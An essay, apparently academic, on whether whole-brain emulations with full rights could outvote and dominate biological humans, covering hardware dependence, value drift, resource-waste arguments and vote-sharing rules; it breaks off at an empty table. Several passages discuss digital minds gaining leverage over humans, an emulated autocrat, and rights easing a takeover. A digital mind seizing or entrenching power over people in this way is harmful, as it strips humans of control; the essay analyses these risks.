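All these sources of power have a physical weakness. In the comments under Caplan's review on Econlib, Hanson listed what emulations need to subsist, including computers, energy, cooling, structures and communication. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg's warning that anyone with access to the system running an emulation could erase or change it.

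Chomanski adapts a definition of vulnerability from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. One person is vulnerable to another if she needs something to flourish that only he can supply, and he can withhold it as he pleases. Chomanski treats vulnerability as a matter of degree. A person is less vulnerable if more independent suppliers exist, if she needs the thing less, or if rules limit the supplier's discretion. An emulation on a single company's server with no backup is about as vulnerable as anyone could be, and much less safe than one with copies in five countries.

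Emulations might therefore win a majority of votes without being able to enforce the laws they pass. Suppose they are 60% of the electorate and pass a law that confiscates human pensions, while biological humans still staff the army, the police and the power stations. If those humans refuse to carry out the law, it has no effect, and the emulations have won an election without gaining political power in the sense that the second premise requires.

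Switching off the computers would be too drastic a response to most political disputes, though. If emulations have full legal rights, erasing them would be mass murder, and even threatening it would be a serious crime. A shutdown would also ruin many of the people threatening it, since retired humans would be living on the profits of the emulation economy. They might take that risk to prevent their own destruction, but they would be unlikely to take it to prevent a 5% tax rise. Data centre owners would also have to agree, and each would be tempted to keep collecting rent while the others shut down.

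Backups further weaken the threat of cutting off an emulation's power. An emulation with a saved copy elsewhere would lose some memories but would not cease to exist. Shutting down a data centre on polling day could still keep the emulations running there from voting.

Speed would partly protect emulations from such attacks. If soldiers needed an hour to reach a data centre, emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would have about six weeks to plan a response, contact a court or hire guards. But they couldn't send files faster than the cables allowed, and guards with human bodies would travel no faster than the soldiers.

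Attackers might prefer to capture the computers intact. Bostrom and Shulman point out that massacring a human population destroys a country's production, but a hacker who replaced a population of digital minds could keep the hardware and run other minds on it. This makes conquest more profitable, and the winner might be whoever had the best hackers. Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that emulation would be comparatively safe if people could enforce property rights in computing time, and more likely to destabilise world politics if computing time were easy to steal.

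### How long the dependence would last

Any measure that succeeded in protecting emulations from abuse would also make it much harder for biological humans to threaten an emulated majority through its hardware. Sandberg suggests legally protecting the hardware that emulations run on, or letting them own it, since it is in a sense their body. He also suggests encryption and tamper-resistant machines. Chomanski doubts that governments would reliably enforce such protections, because officials can be as selfish as anyone else. He proposes that emulations use their wages to pay competing protection agencies, and that they be free to choose their citizenship, so that countries would compete for their taxes by treating them well.

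Full legal rights would weaken human control over the hardware that emulations run on. An emulation with property rights could buy a server, a generator and a security contract. A society could keep the power to switch emulations off by denying them these rights, but it would then be keeping people in a condition that Chomanski compares to the dependence of very small children.

Even emulations that owned their hardware would depend on biological workers for a time, and some of those workers would have more leverage than others. A cut in electricity or cooling could stop a data centre within minutes or hours, once its backup systems ran out. A strike by repair crews would take weeks or months to cause serious trouble. Chips last for years, so a strike at chip factories would give emulations years of calendar time to find replacements. To become independent, emulations would need robot bodies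 good enough to generate power, repair machines, make chips and defend the sites where this work is done.

How soon emulations stopped depending on human workers would depend mostly on economic growth. Their dependence could end within months of the first capable robots at the pace of Hanson's scenario, or last for decades if robots improved slowly. Control of electricity matters most in the short run, so a government that wanted to preserve this check on emulations' power could require human crews at power stations long after machines were cheaper.

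A country that kept human crews in control of the hardware would face steady pressure to replace them with emulations. Each replacement would save money, and no single one would look like a transfer of power. Competition between countries would add to the pressure. Shulman argues that a country which allowed self-sacrificing emulations could quickly gain an economic and military lead over countries that restricted them, and that those countries might then drop their restrictions. He also suspects that regulations on emulations would be difficult to enforce without emulated police officers. If he is right, biological humans would come to rely on emulations to guard the hardware's off switch as well. Bostrom and Shulman see a role for automated security forces, but even they want several groups in society to control those forces jointly so that nobody can use them for a coup.

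## Whether emulations would hold different moral views

Emulations who won elections and secured their own hardware could decide the law, but biological humans would notice little change if both groups wanted the same laws. At first they might. A woman who opposes the death penalty and eats meat would still oppose the death penalty and want meat when she first became an emulation. If everyone became an emulation and made the same number of copies, the emulated vote would initially match the biological one.

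Emulations' moral views could closely match those of biological humans even if only a few people were copied, as long as those people were chosen at random. Suppose voters split evenly on a moral question, 1,000 randomly chosen people are each copied the same number of times, and every copy keeps its original's opinion. The emulated vote would then usually fall within about three percentage points of 50%. With only ten originals, the split would be 70 to 30 or more lopsided about a third of the time. Emulations would differ much from humans as a group only if a few originals accounted for most of the copies, the choice of originals was biased, or something changed the emulations' minds afterwards.

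### Which people become emulations

The selection of people to emulate would almost certainly be biased. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson thinks the few hundred to a thousand people copied to make most emulations would provide all the variation in values that the economy needs. But an economy can work well when its workers share the values of ambitious professionals, whose politics may differ a lot from those of the retired, the ill or the devout.

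*The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey in which 1,007 English-speaking adults read a story about a scientist who uses tiny robots to transfer his mind to a computer, leaving his body limp on the floor. Approval of the scientist's action correlated weakly with Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others for personal gain (0.18), and with willingness to sacrifice one person to save several (0.26). These traits accounted for about 3% and 7% of the variation in approval. The researchers had predicted a link with psychopathy and tested Machiavellianism only after that link proved fragile. Approving of a fictional scientist is also different from volunteering for a scan, and employers would choose which volunteers to copy. The study is a reason to screen early candidates, but it doesn't show that manipulative people would dominate.

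Religion might matter more. Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues summarise earlier research in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, reporting that people who feared death approved more of mind uploading, while religiosity may have lowered approval. If most devout people refused to be scanned, emulated voters would be more secular than biological ones from the start, and laws on abortion or assisted dying might change even if no emulation changed her mind.

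Copying would also select for people who are willing to have their copies deleted. Such people might be more accepting of killing in general, though someone can easily think that deleting a backed-up copy is harmless and that shooting a human is murder.

### New interests and long lives

An emulation's values stay the same on the first day, but her circumstances change completely. Living in a data centre would give her strong opinions about electricity prices, computing taxes and the rules on deletion, just as people who buy a house often develop strong opinions about property tax.

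Sometimes an emulation would keep her old moral principle but draw a new rule from it. Most people think nobody should spend years in jail awaiting trial. For an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, a month in custody lasts about 83 subjective years. She could demand to be tried within an hour, and a biological judge who refused might hold the same principle. The court could slow her down while she waited, but she would lose contact with everyone she knew who still ran at her usual speed.

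Over longer periods, the principles might change. On the website for his book, Hanson writes that emulations "reject many of the values we hold dear" and that their lives differ from ours as much as ours differ from those of farmers and foragers. Caplan replied on Econlib that Hanson exaggerates how dramatically humans have changed. They may both be partly right. People in many societies once accepted slavery and public torture, though their brains were much like ours, so having a human brain doesn't guarantee that an emulation would hold present-day morals. But they also loved their children and resented cheats, which suggests that some human values may persist.

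Hanson makes a similar distinction in a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*. He compares those who judge future people to parents who consider disowning a child for refusing to fight in a war. He says the parents should first ask whether patriotism is one of their core values or an opinion they adopted to support a deeper value. If emulations mostly revised such supporting opinions, biological humans might dislike the new laws but still recognise the reasons for them.

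Nobody knows how quickly emulations' morals would drift. Emulations that lived a thousand subjective years in one calendar year would have plenty of time to develop new religions and ideologies. But much moral change in human societies happens when young people grow up with different views and replace their elders. A population that reproduces by copying adults has no children to grow up with different views, and employers who restarted saved copies would keep bringing back older opinions. Emulations' morals might therefore change more slowly than humans' per subjective year, but still faster per calendar year.

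### Edited minds and competition

Bostrom and Shulman also expect that people will be able to reprogram a digital mind's goals directly, changing it in ways that experience can't easily. They worry about users who alter their own motives without foreseeing the drawbacks and then don't want to change back, because they now judge the change by their new motives. For example, an emulation might remove her guilt about neglecting her biological parents so that she can concentrate at work, and then lack the guilt that would have made her regret doing so. Employers and religious authorities might press for such edits, and governments might force them on people to secure loyalty.

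Full legal rights would make forced editing a serious crime but would probably leave voluntary editing legal. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that an earlier saved version of the mind could observe the effects of a change and approve or veto it. This would catch many mistakes, but the edited emulation might refuse to let her former self overrule her, and a court that treated her as an adult citizen might side with her. Early edits would also be crude. Shulman expects most experimental alterations to leave emulations impaired or mentally ill, so large deliberate changes in values would probably come after the first elections.

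Biological humans might want to use the same tools to make emulations friendlier to them. Shulman and Bostrom consider building new minds that reliably support certain privileges for humans. They point out that programmers have to give an artificial mind some preferences, so there may be no neutral default. That defence of choosing a mind's preferences is much weaker for emulations, because the original person's character is an obvious default. Altering that character before the emulation first runs would be like operating on an adult's brain to secure her vote.

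Competition could change the population's values even if no individual's values changed. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) gives the example of the Hutterites, a Protestant sect that opposes birth control and has grown because its women have averaged about nine children. Among emulations that can copy themselves, the same process could take months. Suppose 1% of emulations believe they have a duty to copy themselves and double their number every month, while the rest double every two months. After about 13 months, half of all emulations would hold the belief.

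Bostrom also describes two more extreme outcomes. In one, emulations live by repetitive, high-intensity work, because those who spend time on jokes, music and friendship lose out to those who don't. In the other, they gradually replace parts of their own minds with hired modules for arithmetic, language and eventually personal decisions. Doing one's own thinking becomes a hobby, like growing one's own vegetables. In the end, there may be complex, productive systems but no conscious beings to benefit from them.

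He doesn't predict either outcome and argues only that nobody should be confident that evolution will keep producing things people value. The second outcome would also leave no emulations in the strict sense, since the modules would no longer think as any particular person would. Shulman warns that competition might produce "quite inhuman values" and suggests selecting and testing the earliest emulations for benevolence. Limits on copying would slow the process for everyone, including emulations who value humor and music and would presumably vote to preserve them.

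All these pressures would also divide emulations from one another. Hanson suggests on Overcoming Bias that copies who do different work may diverge in values as well as skills. A clan of surgeons and a clan of advertisers might disagree more with each other than either does with biological voters. These differences make a united emulated majority less likely, unless most emulations have the same reason to disagree with biological humans, which might be the cost of keeping a human alive.

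### The argument from waste

Lucius Caviola, who co-wrote the expert forecast of digital minds, argues that emulations could have exactly the same values as humans and still decide to stop supporting biological humans. He builds on Shulman and Bostrom's idea of super-beneficiaries, digital minds that could live well on very few resources. If such minds are possible, the resources used to support one human could instead support many other good lives. Emulations might then see humans roughly as people see chimpanzees, as creatures that matter but not enough to devote many resources to.

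Shulman and Bostrom give a hypothetical case in which the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. They consider this a powerful reason to favour the digital minds when energy is scarce. The difference in financial cost depends on the price of hardware. The $33,000 a year that supports a biological human would run 375 emulations at one cent an hour each, but fewer than four at $1 an hour. At $100 an hour, one emulation would cost as much as 27 humans, and biological voters could make the argument from waste against emulations.

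An unedited emulation is also less of a super-beneficiary than many other digital minds. It is easy to copy, has low living costs and can gain extra subjective years by running faster, all of which are advantages that Shulman and Bostrom list. But it keeps the human tendency to get bored and to stop enjoying what it already has. Giving it constant bliss or desires that are trivially easy to satisfy would require editing its mind.

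Caviola uses a hypothetical to illustrate how people might reach the same conclusion through ordinary morality. He imagines a group of humans who could live good lives only at a cost of a trillion dollars. He thinks people would help them up to a point, but might eventually choose to reduce or humanely "phase out" the group. He does not endorse doing so. Emulations might reason the same way about biological humans, and perhaps discourage births instead of killing anyone.

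The sum is less decisive than it sounds, because voters' reactions would also depend heavily on how many people are in the group and what else the money would buy. The United States spends more than a trillion dollars a year on Social Security, mostly on pensions, and politicians who propose cutting it tend to lose elections. Few voters would object if the sum kept 50 million people comfortable, but many would if it kept ten people alive while millions starved. Caviola's argument therefore needs both a very large gap in efficiency and real scarcity.

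The argument also depends on emulations caring about total well-being, including that of copies who don't exist yet. Shulman and Bostrom say that a simple utilitarian would have to transfer everything to existing super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once it was no longer useful. Most people aren't simple utilitarians, and their emulations wouldn't be either. Many think we should make people happy but have no duty to create more happy people. An emulation who agreed wouldn't consider a human's pension wasteful merely because the money could have paid for another thousand copies.

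### Why emulations might protect biological humans

Caviola also lists reasons for emulations to treat humans well, and these would protect different numbers of people for different lengths of time.

Emulations' attachment to their biological families would be strongest at first, when many still had living parents, siblings and spouses. They would feel less attached to strangers, and most biological humans would never have been scanned or had close emulated relatives. Emulations might also respect humans for having created them. But Caplan (Econlib, 2016) thinks empathy evolved mainly to encourage cooperation among humans, so people won't feel much of it for emulations. If he is right, emulations who no longer worked or ate with biological humans might stop feeling much for them too.

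Emulations might value humans as part of the world's variety, as people value rare species and might pay to bring back the woolly mammoth. But a few thousand people in a pleasant reserve would be enough to keep the species going, so this would not give emulations a reason to protect most humans.

Respect for law would protect more people, because it would cover every pension and title deed. Caviola compares such respect to that of countries that keep a royal family because it is part of the system. Shulman and Bostrom mention the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family as minorities that many people think it right to support at considerable expense. But a law-abiding majority can change the law. Emulations who would never steal a pension might vote to tax it heavily, and think they had acted as good citizens because they followed the correct procedure.

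Abundance is the most promising reason while the economy is growing. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving humans 0.01% and super-beneficiaries the rest. For someone who wants to maximise total well-being, the third policy is 99.99% as good as the second. For ordinary humans, they think it might be at least 90% as good as the first, because digital minds would create so much wealth. If output grew 10,000-fold, 0.01% of it would equal today's entire economy. At Hanson's monthly doubling rate, that growth would take a little over 13 months.

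Even a small percentage of resources can look large to someone who counts the lives it could support. If the economy supported ten trillion emulations, 0.01% of its resources would support another billion. Growth would also slow eventually, and keeping the human share would then mean giving up something emulations wanted. Abundance would make it easier for emulations to be kind to humans, but it wouldn't give them a reason to be, so it would work best if they also respected the law or saw humans as family.

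### Reproduction, land and animals

People can often settle a dispute over interests with a payment, but someone who thinks a practice is evil is unlikely to accept money to tolerate it. Three likely disputes involve both interests and moral convictions, to different degrees.

Disputes over limits on reproduction would at first be mainly about interests. Biological humans would want to restrict copying to protect their votes and public benefits, while clans that earned money by copying would want to be free to do it. Poor emulations might side with the humans, since fewer copies would mean higher wages. A rule that looked neutral could still favour one group. For example, everyone might have to post the bond that Shulman and Bostrom suggest for prospective parents. Running an emulation for 18 years at one cent an hour would cost about $1,600, whereas raising a human child in a rich country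 costs a few hundred thousand dollars. If the bond had to cover the full cost, it would hardly slow copying but would stop most humans from having children. The two sides could also disagree about whether creating a happy person is good in itself, but people would probably settle on the answer that served their interests.

Emulations and humans would disagree about land and energy almost entirely because their interests differ. A hectare of wheat feeds about a dozen people, while a hectare of solar panels would produce around 50 kilowatts on average even in a cloudy country. That would run 50 emulations if each used one kilowatt, which is a guess. Emulations would also have less personal reason to pay for clean air, because they don't breathe. The two groups should be able to bargain, since emulations don't need fertile soil or mild weather and could build in deserts or buy the land they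 wanted. The dispute would become a moral one if emulations came to think it wrong to grow wheat on land that could support more lives by powering emulations, or if humans believed that a landscape deserved protection for its own sake.

The treatment of animals is the clearest moral dispute of the three. An emulation doesn't need meat, leather or medicines tested on mice, and can enjoy a simulated steak. She begins with her original's opinion of farming, but people find it easier to condemn a practice once they have stopped benefiting from it. She would lose nothing if livestock were banned, while biological humans would lose food, jobs and traditions. Biological vegetarians would probably vote with the emulations. Bostrom and Shulman hope for a future that accommodates many different values and includes help for nonhuman animals.

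The ban might even be right, so a moral difference between the groups does not necessarily create a risk of bad laws. Emulations' views could also shift in the opposite direction. A mind that had not seen a living animal for a thousand subjective years might care very little whether a new data centre destroyed a forest.

### Holding a view, voting for it and enforcing it

Even if most emulations thought eating meat was wrong, they might not vote to ban it. Many people disapprove of adultery but would oppose making it a crime, because they don't want the law to enforce every moral rule. An emulation might likewise give up simulated steak without wanting to stop her biological neighbours from eating meat. If a ban did pass, inspectors would have to close farms and courts would have to punish people who kept pigs in secret. A constitution might block the ban first, or human police might refuse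 to enforce it. Whether a majority would be entitled to impose a ban is a separate question.

Biological humans can hold a moral view without planning to act on it, as two economists, Hanson and Caplan, showed in an exchange on Econlib (2016). Hanson rated humanity's reaching the emulation stage at 5, and the same outcome followed a year later by the extinction of biological humans at 4.9. Caplan wrote that such an extinction would be "the worst thing that ever happened", but he was sure that Hanson would be horrified to see robots wipe out everyone he knew. An emulation of Hanson might give the same ratings and still be horrified if it happened.

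The argument from waste could do harm with much less enforcement than a ban on meat would need. A legislature that thought human hospitals were poor value could stop funding them. People who would never vote to persecute a minority often vote against paying for services it needs. Nobody would go to prison, and emulated voters might feel that they had forced nothing on anyone. Biological humans with savings could pay for their own care, but those without savings could die for lack of it.

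Emulations might seriously coerce humans even if both held the same values. Roger Dearnaley argues in *3. Uploading* that it is a dangerous mistake to assume an emulation is safe because it has human values, since Stalin had human desires too. He distinguishes wanting things for oneself from wanting what is best for others, which he says is rare enough in humans to have a special name, love. People with ordinary abilities already need locks, police and courts to restrain one another. Those restraints might fail against a mind that could think much faster or improve its own intelligence, and Dearnaley thinks even a very moral person with such power could become an autocrat who micromanages everyone else's life.

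He also rejects the hope that virtual palaces would keep emulated dictators happy. Dictators want security, admiration and obedience as well as luxury. They rarely retire, because they have made too many enemies to give up power safely.

Dearnaley's evidence is mostly the history of autocrats, and he admits that they may be a biased sample. People who fight their way to absolute power are probably more ruthless than most. An emulation with one vote among 300 million is also in a very different position from Stalin. His warning applies best to a single mind or clan far ahead of the rest, such as a fast minister whom nobody can supervise, and much less to an emulated majority whose members disagree and compete. He also points out that emulations wouldn't reliably care about one another's interests either. Most of them would be as vulnerable to an emulated dictator as biological humans would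 be, which would give both groups a reason to keep courts and elections working.

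## Whether it would be wrong for biological humans to be outvoted

In 2024 about 75 million Americans voted for Kamala Harris, who lost to Donald Trump. Few people think that losing, by itself, wronged those voters. If emulations one day outvoted biological humans, the biological humans would likewise need some reason besides losing to claim that they had been wronged.

### The case for an emulated majority

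An emulation with full legal rights is a citizen. She pays taxes, the police can arrest her, and a change in the law can ruin her. If she has the same moral status as a biological human with the same mind, it's hard to see why her vote should count for less because she runs on chips. If 60% of citizens want a law, letting the other 40% decide would give each member of the majority less say than each member of the minority.

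American history gives some support to this view. In *Human Enhancements and Voting*, Blodgett-Ford (2021) recalls that the American colonists revolted partly because Parliament taxed them without giving them representation. In the *Dred Scott* decision of 1857, the Supreme Court held that even free descendants of enslaved Africans could not be citizens. For about a century after the Constitution gave black men the vote, southern states used poll taxes and literacy tests to keep most black citizens from voting. Blodgett-Ford writes about people with physical or mental enhancements, and she expects those in power to try to exclude anyone who seems "other" or "lesser". She also warns that if enhancement became normal, voters might come to regard unenhanced humans as disabled and take away their right to vote. An emulated majority could take the vote away from biological humans too, which would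 be much worse than outvoting them.

All of this assumes that emulations are people. *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement* (2026) argues that disagreement about whether AI systems are conscious could be deep and hard to resolve, and that continuing public deliberation is the best way to live with it. A biological voter who thought emulations were not conscious would not accept that a majority had outvoted her. She would think that machines had decided the election, however fairly it was run.

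### Emma's vote

*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) argues that denying such a mind the vote would wrong it. Its example is Emma, whom a fictional company called OpenMind builds around 2080 and trains until her goals fit human values. Emma is at least as capable as a normal adult. Laws, markets and company rules shape her life, but she can't vote, own property or sign a contract. OpenMind also stops her from forming political opinions, in case they annoy its customers. Bradley and Saad argue that a rational agent with Emma's abilities has a significant interest in having a say over the arrangements that affect her, so excluding her plausibly wrongs her. They call this wrongful disenfranchisement, one of ten wrongs in her story, along with brainwashing, confinement and exploitation.

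Emma, whom Bradley and Saad call a whole-brain emulation, isn't a copy of any particular person, because uploading one is still far beyond the technology in the story. Instead, OpenMind scans thousands of volunteers and sets many of her parameters to averages across their brains. The resulting emulation is incoherent at first. It needs the equivalent of several million years of brain activity to reach something like dreaming or psychosis, and another million or so to think clearly. Since Emma has no original, she can't remember ever having been a citizen.

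The argument still holds, because it depends on what Emma can do and who governs her, not on her origin. It is stronger for an emulation in the strict sense, because a woman who voted in the last election, had her brain scanned and then found her name missing from the register would have lost the right to vote, which Emma never had.

Emma's story also gives a reason for caution that Bradley and Saad don't pursue. OpenMind edits her values until she holds them deeply, then sells huge numbers of copies of her. If every copy could vote, the company would in effect have millions of votes. So the argument gives Emma a claim to some say in politics, but it doesn't entitle her maker to multiply that say at will. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) favours letting digital people own property, make contracts and sue, but it also warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by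 giving digital people more legitimate power.

### Who belongs in the electorate

An electorate can't settle its own membership by a vote, because somebody first has to decide who may vote in it. Democratic theorists have two main proposals. One would include everyone whose interests a decision affects, and the other would include everyone subject to the law.

The first proposal gives a vote to everyone a law affects, and the second gives one to everyone who must obey it. They agree about an emulation who lives under the same laws as her biological neighbours, but they can disagree about emulations in another country. Suppose 10 billion emulations live in data centres in Iceland and run on American chips. An American law restricting chip exports would affect all of them, so under the first proposal they could claim a vote on it, and they would outnumber 200 million American voters by 50 to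 one. The second proposal would give them no vote, because they don't have to obey American law. Biological humans who want to keep their majority should therefore prefer the second. But the first might give a larger say to people who are more affected, which would help biological humans on a law about food, where they would have far more at stake.

Both proposals also need a condition on what can be a voter. A dam affects a river, and New Zealand has made a river a legal person, but nobody wants the river to vote. A voter presumably needs interests of her own, which may require consciousness. She must also be able to follow laws and perhaps to judge whether the authority behind them is legitimate. Many AI systems might be unable to make that judgement. Caviola and Saad add that some digital minds may not want to take part in politics. An emulation would have her original's judgement and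 interest in politics, so the only real doubt would be whether she is conscious.

Deciding how many votes emulations should get is harder than deciding whether they should vote at all. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that democratic theory relies on assumptions about personal identity that would not hold for artificial persons. If a system copies itself at will and merges with its copies, there may be no clear answer to how many persons it contains, in which case "one person, one vote" doesn't determine how many votes it should get. Emulations are an easier case as long as they don't merge. Two copies who have spent ten years apart, with different jobs and spouses, are two people by almost any standard, while two copies that started a minute before the polls closed look much more like one person voting twice. An emulated majority made up of long-separated copies would therefore have a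 far better claim to govern than one made up of copies started just before the vote.

### Losing every time

Most minorities can hope to win a later election, but biological humans might not, because emulated minds that can double their numbers in months could reduce them from 40% of voters to 4% within a few years. The philosopher Philip Pettit worries about "sticky" minorities, which the majority outvotes again and again, according to a summary published by IEET, a technology think tank.

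Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, describe an extreme case in which a jurisdiction with 2,000,001 white voters and 1,000,000 black voters, all with equal votes, regularly holds a referendum on white supremacy. Every white voter votes yes, every black voter votes no, and this will continue for the foreseeable future. The black voters clearly have an objection, but it is hard to say what it is, because their votes count the same as everyone else's.

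Abizadeh (2021), in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, argues that members of a minority have less power than members of the majority, who can count on many others wanting what they want. He calls this advantage the power of numbers, and concludes that political equality sometimes requires unequal procedures, such as federalism. If he is right, outnumbered biological humans could ask for extra voting weight on grounds of equality.

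Ingham and Kolodny doubt that individual members of the minority have less power. If one white voter had voted no, he would have joined the losing side, and if one black voter had voted yes, she would have joined the winning side, but neither would have changed the result. Each has almost the same influence on it. To find a difference, Abizadeh would have to assume that if one white voter had changed his mind, the rest would have changed theirs too, because the same social causes shape them all. Ingham and Kolodny compare this to thinking a man has power over the weather because rain usually follows his prayers, even though he prays for rain only on mornings when the forecast predicts it.

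The assumption is less far-fetched for recent copies of one emulation, since an argument that persuaded one of them would probably persuade the others. But one copy's vote wouldn't cause the others to vote the same way, so the objection about the man and the rain still applies.

Ingham and Kolodny also show that someone who usually loses can have more power than someone who usually wins. Their example has one minority voter and four majority voters. Two of the four always oppose her, and the other two both take her side with probability *p*, which is below one half. Abizadeh's own measure, which counts a winning vote for more when fewer people share the credit, gives her more power than one of her constant opponents whenever *p* is above 3/23, or about 13%. At 15% she would lose 85% of the time, but whenever she won, the result would depend on her vote.

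Biological humans could be in a similar position if emulations disagreed with one another. Suppose 20% of voters are humans, 45% are emulations who favour a new tax, and 35% are emulations who oppose it. If the humans vote together, they decide the result. United humans would lose only when more than five in eight emulations voted against them.

Another difficulty for Abizadeh is that libertarians and Bolsheviks are persistently outvoted too, and few people think they are owed extra votes. He tries to exclude them by defining persistent minorities by social position, such as race, language or class. Ingham and Kolodny reply that his account of power would apply to the Bolsheviks just as well. Biological humans resemble a racial minority more than a party, since they didn't choose to have bodies. They could join the majority by being scanned, but the scan might kill them, and a religious minority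 still has a complaint even if its members could convert.

If losing every time doesn't make each loser less powerful, much of the wrong in the referendum example presumably comes from white supremacy itself. If a third of a town's residents always lost votes on the colour of the buses, they would be annoyed, but nobody would call them oppressed. In that case, whether an emulated majority wronged biological humans would depend heavily on the laws it passed. A permanent majority is still more dangerous than a temporary one, because it doesn't have to fear what its opponents would do if they returned to power.

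### A majority that somebody paid for

Biological humans might also object to how the majority came about. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020), which is about proving that each participant in online voting is a real person, holds that nobody should realistically be able to buy more effective voting power. A billionaire who ran 40 million copies of one loyal supporter would break this rule. A firm that copied its best workers purely to fill jobs would break it too, because the rule concerns what money can buy, not what the buyer intends. The paper would also exclude all non-human digital entities, but this exclusion is aimed at bots and fake accounts. Applying it to emulations would assume that they aren't people.

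Each copy starts life with a job, a landlord and a stake in the law, and refusing her a vote would punish her for someone else's decision. The youngest of ten children doesn't lose her vote because her parents had a large family. If a legislature doesn't act before a million copies are made, it will have to either dilute everyone else's votes or deny equal votes to people who didn't ask to exist.

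Blodgett-Ford argues that voting rights aren't legitimate if they come "by fiat" to people who had no part in designing the system. A legislature of biological humans would almost certainly write the first laws on copying, and if it acted early, the emulations those laws govern wouldn't be there to object. By her standard, emulations could fairly ask to reopen the laws later. Biological humans would have the same claim to take part if an emulated majority wanted to rewrite the constitution.

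### Defences of human privilege

Biological humans could claim a right to special treatment instead of disputing the majority's credentials. Shulman and Bostrom consider two ways to defend this claim.

One argument for favoring biological humans relies on bargaining power. Some contractarian theories treat justice as the terms the parties would agree to, which lets the stronger party ask for more. If humans controlled the power stations when the two groups settled the rules, they might be entitled to a large share of resources. Shulman and Bostrom say that weighing interests by bargaining power comes "perilously close" to the view that might makes right. Relying on this argument would also be a bad long-term strategy for biological humans. They would have accepted a principle that would entitle emulations to almost everything once emulations ran their own power stations.

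The other defence is that, out of loyalty, a community or a species may perhaps favour its own members over outsiders who are just as deserving. States already do this when they spend far more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that people once used similar arguments, now discredited, to justify the oppression of many human groups and the abuse of animals. They ask whether discriminating in favour of humans would be like a doctrine of racial supremacy. They accept that we may owe different things to minds very different from ours, but say this does not justify treating emulations differently, because emulations are so similar to us.

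Loyalty to a community is easier to defend than loyalty to a species, but it doesn't exclude emulations. Shulman and Bostrom note that digital minds could be part of our social life as administrators, advisers, factory workers or assistants, and that we might have closer ties to them than to human strangers in distant countries. A father would be unlikely to put a biological stranger ahead of his emulated daughter. Loyalty to the species might exclude her, though it isn't obvious that a mind with a human childhood and a human family is outside the species in the sense that matters. Emulations could also adopt the principle of favouring one's own kind, which would be very bad for biological humans if emulations were the majority.

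Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking whether we would accept an arrangement if both groups were biological. Giving one group extra votes merely because of what its members are would fail that test. Protecting people who can't live without food and clean air should pass, because most of us already accept higher costs to support people with greater needs.

### Outvoted or dominated

In *On the People's Terms*, Pettit argues that a state can coerce people without dominating them if they share equally in controlling those in power. By domination he means living at the mercy of another's will, even a kindly one. His "tough-luck test" for this is, roughly, that people who lose a vote should be able to think that they were unlucky this time, and not that a hostile or indifferent power has imposed its will on them.

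A biological human could apply the test by asking whether the law places any burden on its supporters, whether she still has a real chance to change it, and whether it leaves her enough to live on. The philosopher Thomas Christiano gives a reason to insist on the last condition however large the majority is. His *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* bases democracy, liberal rights and an economic minimum on one principle, that society should publicly treat its members as equals. *The Limits of Democratic Authority* (Ten, 2011) summarises these rights as including freedom of conscience, private pursuits and association. An assembly that took away some people's rights or livelihood would violate the principle that gives it authority.

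The test doesn't entitle a minority to block whatever it dislikes. *When Should the Majority Rule?* distinguishes limits on majorities that are essential to liberal democracy from limits that subvert it. *Guarding Against Minority Rule* (2026) warns against institutions that let partisan minorities thwart or rule over majorities. If biological humans were 20% of voters and could veto every budget, emulations would have a stronger claim than biological humans to be the dominated group.

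Suppose emulations raise income tax by five percentage points for everyone. A biological human who lives on $40,000 a year from investments pays $2,000 more. She has been outvoted but not dominated, because emulations pay the higher rate too, some of them will oppose it, and she can campaign with them to reverse it. A 50% tax on food and rent, however, would formally apply to everyone but cost emulations almost nothing. If it left poor humans unable to eat, it would amount to domination.

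A ban on eating meat is harder to judge. Emulations would again give up nothing, but that alone doesn't settle whether the ban would be wrong. When the British Parliament banned hunting foxes with packs of dogs in 2004, most supporters of the ban had never hunted. A meat ban would aim to protect animals, many biological vegetarians would support it, and people can live without meat. If the legislature heard the farmers, compensated them and exempted anyone who needed meat for medical reasons, biological humans would have been outvoted fairly, though they could reasonably complain about losing a private freedom. That judgment would change if the ban were the tenth law in a row to restrict only biological humans and pass despite their nearly unanimous objection, because such a run could hardly be bad luck.

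Governments already take farmland for roads and railways, usually with compensation. If emulations took 1% of farmland for data centres, paid a fair price and left plenty of food to buy, the farmers would have lost an ordinary political fight. Taking all farmland would be domination even if 99% of voters approved, because the losers would starve and couldn't contest the law at the next election. Compensation wouldn't help if there was no food left to buy. If emulations promised to feed everyone from factories instead, but owned the factories and could stop deliveries whenever they liked, biological humans would still be at their mercy even if the food always arrived.

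## Voting and copying rules that could share power

Before emulated minds became a majority, a legislature that feared their domination could change how votes count, limit copying, or prevent an ordinary majority from changing some rights of biological humans. Most of these proposals are only a few paragraphs long, and the evidence for and against them consists of argument and arithmetic.

### One vote for each original

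A contributor to *Ideas wanted* proposed vote-splitting, under which a person shares her single vote with all her copies, so the total number of votes stays constant. If copies start with the opinions of the person they came from, copying can't change an election result unless someone later changes their mind. *3. Uploading* defends much the same rule as fair, arguing that votes should be counted by original biological person because every emulation once had a body. The emulation inherits the person's vote if the scan was destructive, but she and her copies have to share it if the scan left her unharmed.

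If 30 out of 100 people are scanned without harm and each has 99 copies made, there are 2,970 emulations and 100 biological humans. If every running mind gets a vote, emulations hold 2,970 of 3,070 votes, or about 97%. If each scanned person instead shares one vote equally with her copies, each of them has a hundredth of a vote, and emulations hold 30 × 0.99 = 29.7 votes out of 100. Making 999 copies of each person would raise the emulations' share only to 29.97%.

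Births and deaths change this result, because children bring new votes while copies don't, and emulations needn't die. Suppose the 100 people have 100 children, the children do the same, and each generation dies before the next one votes:

| Who is alive | Emulated votes | Biological votes | Emulated share |
|---|---|---|---|
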